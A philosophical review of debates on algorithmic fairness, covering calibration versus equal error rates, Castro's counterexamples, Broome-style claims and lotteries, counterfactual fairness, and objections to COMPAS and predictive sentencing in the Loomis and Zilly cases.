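Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* begins with the difference between belief and action. A doctor may think it very unlikely that a baby found near a bat has rabies, and still recommend treatment because the disease is fatal without it. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. Accurate beliefs aren't enough to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on how bad the possible mistakes are. Calibration helps a court decide what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns how the court treats that person.

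This division is less sharp than it sounds. Long points out that if a score means a lower risk for Black defendants than for white ones, a court that detains everyone with that score has in effect set a lower risk threshold for Black defendants, even if it believes it is treating everyone alike. Hellman can accept that this is unfair, because she allows that inaccuracy matters when it works against a group. But an exam that measures men's knowledge less reliably than women's might give men undeserved high marks, so its lower accuracy alone does not show that it treats men unfairly.

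Hellman prefers to compare groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which is a view about how to balance the two mistakes. A court that applied this balance to white defendants and a less protective one to Black defendants would discriminate. In ProPublica's figures, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as though jailing a harmless person mattered less if the person was Black.

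Hellman warns that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on who comes before the court. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, the ratio would differ from what it would be if they arrested people on strong suspicion, even if the court applied the same standard of proof.

Unequal ratios are therefore not in themselves unfair. They give officials a reason to check whether arrest records misrepresent crime, and whether accurate data carry an earlier injustice forward. A parole board carries an injustice forward if it counts childhood abuse against a prisoner because abused people reoffend more often. Hellman's suspicion concerns groups with a history of mistreatment, so Hedden's rooms, whose ratios are 3 and 1, do not refute her. A more serious limitation is that equal ratios can hide a large disparity. If both of a tool's error rates were 40 per cent for one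 group and 10 per cent for another, each group's ratio would be 1.

The philosopher David Gray Grant makes the stronger claim that a fair procedure must have equal error rates, but he changes what counts as an error. ProPublica counted a high score as a mistake if no arrest followed. Grant considers whether the person qualified for the treatment when the court decided, for instance because their real risk was high enough to justify detention. By this definition, Hedden's predictor has an error rate of zero in both rooms because it reads every coin's bias correctly, so the coins are no longer a counterexample.

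Grant worries that evidence about disadvantaged people tends to mislead in one direction. Some risk factors in effect measure a person's economic opportunities, so a low-risk defendant who is poor may look more dangerous than an equally low-risk defendant from a richer background. Grant cites Castro's 2019 paper as one possible account of why equal error rates matter, and the poor defendant seems to have the kind of complaint that Castro's principle recognizes.

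This revision depends on a defendant's real risk, which nobody can observe, and Grant accepts that a court may therefore be unable to tell whether its procedure is fair. His version also still conflicts with calibration in many cases. For those willing to accept less than calibration, Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition called Spanning, which follows from calibration and keeps some of its properties but is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

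### Castro's cases against both measures

Castro considers tools that competent people have built without discriminatory intent, and looks for cases where a measure of fairness conflicts with our judgment of what is fair.

| Case | Measure | Claim under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent Offense | Predictive equality | It is necessary |
| Violent Offense Two | Predictive equality | It is sufficient |
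| ASTROLABE, with biased arrests | Calibration | It is sufficient |
| SEXTANT | Calibration | It is necessary |

In *Violent Offense*, a court has a limited number of vouchers for free anger management counselling and gives them to defendants at high risk of violence. Men commit more violent offences on release, so an imperfect but calibrated tool mistakenly flags a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women. This seems fair, because a man who does not need the counselling can decline it.

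A defender of equal error rates could answer that the harmful mistake here is failing to give a voucher to someone who goes on to be violent. The tool will tend to make this mistake with a larger share of such women, so perhaps fairness requires equal rates of whichever mistake does the harm. But Long's cash payments are a counterexample to this revised demand too. The people who are refused payment and later arrested are disproportionately white, and equalizing that error rate would mean paying some white defendants while refusing Black defendants at the same risk.

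*Violent Offense Two* is another bail case. The designer makes the false positive rates equal by setting a lower bar for labelling women high risk, so some women go to jail to make up for the greater violence of men. The system is still deeply unfair. Few people claim that equal false positive rates are sufficient for fairness, but the case also shows that pursuing equal rates can itself create an injustice.

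Castro argues against calibration by supposing that police arrest Black people more often than white people for crimes that both groups commit at equal rates. ASTROLABE, the invented bail tool, then overpredicts reoffending among Black defendants even though it is calibrated to rearrest. A second tool, SEXTANT, corrects ASTROLABE's judgments for this bias. Black defendants whom SEXTANT labels low-risk are rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label, so SEXTANT fails calibration, but it would be odd to call it unfair for that reason.

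A defender of calibration can reply that the problem is predicting rearrest rather than reoffending. Suppose SEXTANT gives a low label to 100 Black and 100 white defendants, and 20 in each group reoffend. Police rearrest 16 of the Black reoffenders and 8 of the white ones. SEXTANT is then miscalibrated for rearrest, because the rate among defendants labelled low is 16 per cent for Black defendants and 8 per cent for white defendants. But it is perfectly calibrated for reoffending, because the rate is 20 per cent in both groups. Long similarly says that if courts read COMPAS scores as the risk of reoffending, the scores are probably miscalibrated and should be corrected.

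The reply rebuts the SEXTANT counterexample. Castro acknowledges that the argument concerns calibration as people commonly measure it, using rearrests. If they measure it against reoffending instead, ASTROLABE fails and SEXTANT may pass, which fits Castro's own intuitions. But courts have records of arrests and not of undetected crimes, so to check calibration the defender now needs an independent estimate of how biased the police are. Calibration also cannot determine which outcome a tool should predict.

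### Formal fairness and the ultimate rule

That last difficulty is close to Castro's general diagnosis. He thinks the measures, including the newer one called counterfactual fairness, test only *formal fairness*, which is the equal and impartial application of a rule, whatever that rule is.

Castro explains this with a method for telling French bulldogs from Boston terriers. A *classification rule* sorts the dogs by height and weight. It serves an *ultimate rule*, which is to label French bulldogs as French bulldogs. The classification rule gets all 23 terriers right but mislabels five of the 18 bulldogs. Statistical measures can detect this kind of unevenness in a classification rule, but they cannot establish whether the ultimate rule is fair to pursue.

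For a bail tool, the ultimate rule might be to label as high risk everyone who would be arrested again. If the police are biased, that rule is unfair even when the tool applies it evenly. Castro gives a similar example of a school district that hires teachers from the colleges whose graduates have raised test scores most. If minority teachers tend to work in underfunded schools, where scores are hard to raise, and the favoured colleges are not diverse, the policy disadvantages minority applicants even though the pattern in the data is real.

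Replacing rearrest with reoffending would remove one unfair ultimate rule, but a court could still place heavy burdens on people who are already worse off. Hedden and Long agree that calibration is not sufficient for fairness, so they disagree with Castro only over whether it is necessary. With SEXTANT in doubt, Castro's paper has no clear case against requiring calibration to the right outcome. The hiring example is more likely to provide one.

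Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, also urges a move from formal to substantive fairness. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues instead that procedural fairness in computation rests on a single formal criterion and that distributive justice is a separate question. If Hinsch is right, many of Castro's complaints would concern justice rather than procedural fairness. They would be just as serious, and a court would still need to answer them before using the tool.

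Castro still treats the measures as warning signs. Unequal false positive rates in a calibrated tool are evidence of an underlying inequality between the groups, and they are most worrying when the tool burdens the group that is already worse off. But this evidence can mislead. Hedden's predictor is calibrated and the rooms have equal base rates, yet the false positive rates are 30 and 40 per cent because room B contains more borderline cases. In a real tool, such a gap may come from biased arrest records, or only from one group's members being harder to predict.

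## What fairness requires in Castro's later work

If fairness depends partly on which rules a court may follow, and not only on how evenly it applies them, a moral theory has to determine which rules are acceptable. Castro, mostly with co-authors, has tried several theories, including one that the philosopher John Broome developed for scarce goods and lotteries.

### Claims, lotteries and error rates

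Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because we owe it to them, for instance on grounds of need or gratitude. If several people are hungry and one needs food most, that person has the strongest claim, but the others' weaker claims should still be partly satisfied.

Some goods cannot be divided. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, their claims can be satisfied equally only if neither gets it, which would be fair but would waste the kidney. Broome thinks someone should get it, even though that is less fair. A lottery then provides a second-best kind of fairness, because it gives each patient a chance in proportion to their claim.

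Sune Holm (2022), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, uses this idea to defend error-rate balance. A court cannot release every harmless defendant because it cannot tell which ones are harmless, but it might give them equal chances of release, which Holm thinks equal false positive rates would do. Holm's own example is an algorithm that helps doctors decide which patients to refer for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Equal false negative rates would supposedly give every patient with the disease the same chance of a referral. Holm prefers this to predictive parity because he thinks people's claims depend on what they are actually like, not on what a tool predicts.

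Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), reply that a group's false positive rate is not each member's chance of error. A tool might, for example, flag every defendant with two or more earlier arrests. If three of ten harmless Black defendants and three of ten harmless white defendants have that many, the false positive rate is 30 per cent in both groups. Yet nobody had a 30 per cent chance of a mistaken flag, because, given their records, the tool was certain to flag six of these people and certain not to flag the other fourteen.

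The problem also arises for tools that involve real chance. Suppose a tool gives Black women and white men a 40 per cent chance of release, and Black men and white women a 60 per cent chance. If the four groups are the same size, the average chance is 50 per cent for women, men, Black defendants and white defendants, but a Black woman still has a lower chance of release than a Black man.

Holm could answer that chances depend on what one knows. Someone who knew only that a defendant was Black and harmless would put the risk of a mistaken flag at 30 per cent. But it is hard to see why fairness should depend on the estimate of an observer who ignores the arrest record. Castro and Loi leave open another possibility, that parity gives equal chances to "statistical individuals", such as the average harmless man and the average harmless woman. They do not explain why this should matter to a real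 defendant.

### Castro's repair of the theory

In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), Castro keeps Broome's theory but gives up Holm's link between rates and chances. If the universe is deterministic, even a kidney lottery has only one possible result, so every patient's chance is zero or one. The lottery can still be fair, provided nobody rigged it. Suppose the winner has friends on the hospital staff. The lottery was unbiased in this respect if none of the losers would have won by having friends there too. A fair procedure must therefore prevent facts that give nobody a claim to the good from influencing its result.

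*Counterfactual fairness*, a measure proposed by Matt Kusner and colleagues, has the same form. It requires that a decision would have been the same had the person belonged to another demographic group. Checking this takes a causal model, a set of equations for how race, sex and other traits affect one another.

Castro adapts an example in which a law school admits applicants if software predicts a first-year grade average above 3.7. The software uses undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In the model, racism and sexism affect both, but race and sex do not affect how capable or conscientious a person is. An applicant's *counterpart* matches the applicant on everything that race and sex do not affect.

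| | Applicant | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | White man | Black woman |
| Capability and conscientiousness, out of 10 | 7.5 each | 7.5 each |
| Undergraduate grade average | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| LSAT score | 150 | 145 |
| Predicted first-year average | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Decision | Admit | Reject |

The school treats the two differently, so its system is counterfactually unfair. Both predictions may still be accurate, since the same disadvantages could also lower the counterpart's grades at law school. The case resembles the puzzle in Castro's 2019 paper, where good evidence also leads to a wrong. Castro assumes for simplicity that a claim to a place depends only on capability and conscientiousness. On that assumption, the school is also unfair by Broome's standard.

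That covers people with equal claims, but claims often differ in strength. If a court gives out therapy vouchers, for example, defendants who would otherwise commit many crimes may need them more than those who would commit one. In a lottery, the organizer could give two tickets to anyone with a claim twice as strong. Even if the result were determined in advance, those people would win in more *nearby possibilities*, the ways things could have gone with small changes. Castro suggests using this closeness in place of probability, and compares the approach to standards of proof. An innocent person has a stronger claim against a mistaken prison sentence than against a mistaken order to pay damages, so criminal courts use a standard under which mistaken convictions happen less easily.

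Castro's example for software is an imagined law school that makes applicants take the LSAT three times and can require either one or two of their scores to reach a set mark. Race and sex do not affect the scores, and errors in them are random. Suppose a qualified applicant reaches the mark 80 per cent of the time and an unqualified one 30 per cent. If the school requires one passing score, it admits 99 per cent of qualified applicants and 66 per cent of unqualified ones. If it requires two, it admits 90 and 22 per cent. Applicants' prospects then match their claims much better, although qualified applicants do somewhat worse unless the school lowers the mark to fill the freed places.

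A school that looked only at parents' education might be just as accurate overall as one that used the two best scores, but its mistakes would be much harder to escape. A capable applicant whose parents had little schooling would almost always still have been rejected had things gone slightly differently, whereas one who had two bad days at the LSAT could easily have got in. Error rates do not reflect this difference. The same reasoning counts against COMPAS, whose questions cover whether a defendant's parents separated and whether relatives have been arrested. A harmless defendant who scored high because of such answers could not easily have scored low.

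Castro's account is harder to apply than Holm's because nobody can observe nearby possibilities or directly see whether race influenced a score. Castro accepts this and, much like Hellman, treats group error rates as indirect evidence of unfair causes. He leaves the exact definition of closeness for later work.

### Two counterexamples to counterfactual fairness

In *Just Machines*, two years earlier, Castro had argued that counterfactual fairness is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

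The *Internship* case is an argument against the claim that fairness requires counterfactual fairness. An employer needs someone fluent in Spanish and tests applicants for fluency. The test is accurate, and everyone had the opportunity to study Spanish. A non-Hispanic applicant who chose not to study it fails. Had the applicant been Hispanic, they would have learned Spanish without formal study and passed. The test is therefore counterfactually unfair, though there seems to be nothing wrong with it.

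The argument against sufficiency uses SUNDIAL, a hypothetical bail tool that labels defendants high risk if they have both legal knowledge and a mischievous character. Race affects neither trait. But because of where the police work, no white person with legal knowledge comes before the court, so all the defendants labelled high risk are Black, and many of them are harmless. The court could have used another tool, RADAR, which relies on traits more evenly spread among the defendants it sees.

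*Internship* is convincing, but the SUNDIAL example depends on where the causal model begins. If the model includes policing, a Black defendant with a high-risk label would probably never have been in court had they been white. The process from patrol to jail is then counterfactually unfair, even though the software alone is counterfactually fair. The example still shows that checking only the software is not enough.

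The 2022 and 2024 papers are largely compatible. The later one uses counterfactual questions to find out whether the wrong facts influenced a decision, and relies on a theory of claims to determine which facts those are. Castro says explicitly that race or gender may sometimes be relevant to a claim, and that a system can be unfair in ways other than responding to the wrong attributes. In *Internship*, fluency gives an applicant a claim to the job, so the right comparison is between equally fluent applicants of different ethnicities, and the test treats them alike. This requires changing Kusner's definition so that a counterpart shares the traits that ground claims, even if ethnicity affects those traits.

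If the 2024 criterion lets software respond only to facts that ground claims, it rules out using the LSAT in law-school admissions, since a score alone gives nobody a claim to a place. Presumably a school may use the score as evidence of capability. But then a bail court may want to use almost any trait as evidence of dangerousness, so the theory needs an account of which kinds of evidence are acceptable. Broome offers no general theory of claims that would settle this.

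### Different kinds of equality

*Egalitarian Machine Learning* (2023), which Castro wrote with David O'Brien and Ben Schwan, takes a more pluralist approach, arguing that no existing measure of fairness suits every context. People who call a system unfair may be relying on different ideals of equality, so a designer should first work out which ideal applies and then choose a measure that tracks it well enough in that setting.

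For instance, one ideal requires only that a school consider every applicant on merit. A more demanding one also requires that everyone had a sufficient opportunity to acquire the relevant merits. Suppose two local colleges have the same racial mix but only one offers a pre-law course, and a law school admits only people who took it. Race makes no difference to who gets in, so the rule is counterfactually fair. But it violates the more demanding ideal, because students at the other college never had a chance to qualify.

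This view helps explain why counterexamples rarely settle arguments in this field, since a measure can fail in one setting and still be useful in another. The view is less helpful to a court whose members disagree about which ideal governs bail.

### Respect for people whom bias does not affect

Eric Loomis, whose sentence led to the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, is white, so he was not a victim of the racial disparity that ProPublica found. The score may not have changed his sentence, either. Rubel and colleagues still think the court wronged him by failing to respect him as an agent who can form values and live by them.

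In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham call their standard the Reasonable Endorsement Test. Subjecting people to an algorithm is permissible only if principles that all of them could reasonably endorse would allow it. This depends on how reliable the system is, whether people are responsible for the factors it uses, how much is at stake, and whether it places an unjustified extra burden on some people. The test resembles the 2019 principle about risks of error that a person could reasonably reject, but it covers more than error.

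COMPAS fares badly when used in sentencing. Researchers associated with its maker found it accurate in about 68 per cent of cases, its questionnaire covers family events that defendants did not cause, and its scores may affect how long they spend in prison. It also places an extra burden on Black defendants, though Loomis could not raise that objection on his own behalf. If officials used the same scores only to choose drug treatment or housing support, much less would be at stake and defendants could more easily endorse their use.

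The responsibility condition cannot be absolute, because luck affects every criminal sentence, starting with whether the police catch the offender. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a system becomes harder to endorse the more it relies on factors people are not responsible for. They do not specify how much reliance is too much.

They also argue that Loomis was entitled to know how COMPAS had produced his score. He needed this to decide whether and how to appeal, and to understand an important event in his life. The Wisconsin court thought he knew enough, since the software's guide listed the kinds of information it used and he could check his own answers. He could find a wrong entry that way, but he couldn't judge how much weight the secret formula gave it.

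Houston's school district scored teachers with proprietary software and aimed to remove most of those the software rated ineffective. The district refused to correct individual mistakes, because doing so meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might change other teachers' scores. Rubel and colleagues think a teacher could reasonably object even if the mistakes were spread evenly across all groups.

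### Longer sentences for predicted crimes

The most radical criticism applies even to accurate, unbiased and transparent scores. In 2013, Wisconsin convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail, followed by supervision. The judge rejected the deal after seeing Zilly's COMPAS forecast, which the judge called "about as bad as it could be", and sentenced him to two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

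In *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024) argue that no plausible theory of punishment supports lengthening a sentence just because of a forecast like this. If punishment is about what offenders deserve, its severity should match the seriousness of the crime, and Zilly's theft was no more serious because he might steal again. A forecast also does not show why someone is likely to reoffend. A driver who habitually speeds because of an undiagnosed brain lesion may deserve less punishment than one who speeds whenever no police are around, although both are equally likely to reoffend.

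If punishment is instead justified by its good effects, the argument depends on evidence about those effects. Castro and colleagues cite a review by David Roodman, whose best estimate is that additional incarceration in the United States today has no effect on crime. They also cite a finding that the long sentences under California's three-strikes law deterred about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of $4.6 billion, or nearly $150,000 per crime. A related study estimated that spending the same money on police would prevent about a million crimes. Many offenders give little weight to the distant future, so an extra year at the end of a sentence does little to deter them.

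They also reject less common theories. Longer sentences do not seem to educate prisoners morally, and offenders can hardly have consented to a practice most of them have never heard of.

The strongest reply appeals to incapacitation. Whether or not a longer sentence deters anyone, Zilly could not steal from the public while in prison, and detaining the people most likely to reoffend should prevent the most crime per year of imprisonment. Castro and colleagues answer that prisoners can commit crimes inside, and that prison makes people more likely to offend later, which offsets the benefit.

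But an average effect of zero does not show that the effect is zero for high-risk prisoners. Suppose an extra year in prison prevents 60 crimes per 100 high-risk prisoners and 10 per 100 low-risk prisoners, and later causes 30 per 100 in both groups. In a group of 40 high-risk and 60 low-risk prisoners, the extra year prevents 30 crimes and causes 30, but among the 40 high-risk prisoners it prevents 24 and causes 12. The real figures may be quite different, and prison may do the most damage to high-risk people, but evidence about averages cannot show what the effect on them is. Even a real benefit would have to be compared with what the same money could achieve elsewhere.

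Castro and colleagues also answer, without relying on the figures, that legal punishment responds to a crime someone has committed, whereas the extra year responds to crimes that may never happen. They concede that a theory of *crime control* could support the extra year, but deny that this would make it justified punishment. A defender could accept that and call the extra year preventive detention. The state would then need to explain why it may confine Zilly for his risk, but not an equally risky person with no conviction.

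A defender can avoid that difficulty by combining the two aims. On some mixed theories, desert sets an upper limit, and the court may choose a sentence below it for public safety. If two years was within what Zilly's theft deserved, the whole sentence was a response to the theft, and the judge used the forecast only to choose its length. Castro and colleagues reply that mixed theories fail because longer sentences do not reduce crime, but this reply again depends on the averages. Their case is therefore much stronger against sentences that exceed what the crime deserves than against the use of risk within that limit.

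They do not object to every use of risk scores. In one study they cite, high-risk people who completed a cognitive behavioural programme reoffended at half the rate of comparable people who did not take part, while other research suggests that such treatment may make low-risk people more likely to reoffend. Scores could help officials offer programme places to those who would benefit. The argument also does not cover pretrial detention, because it applies only to punishment.
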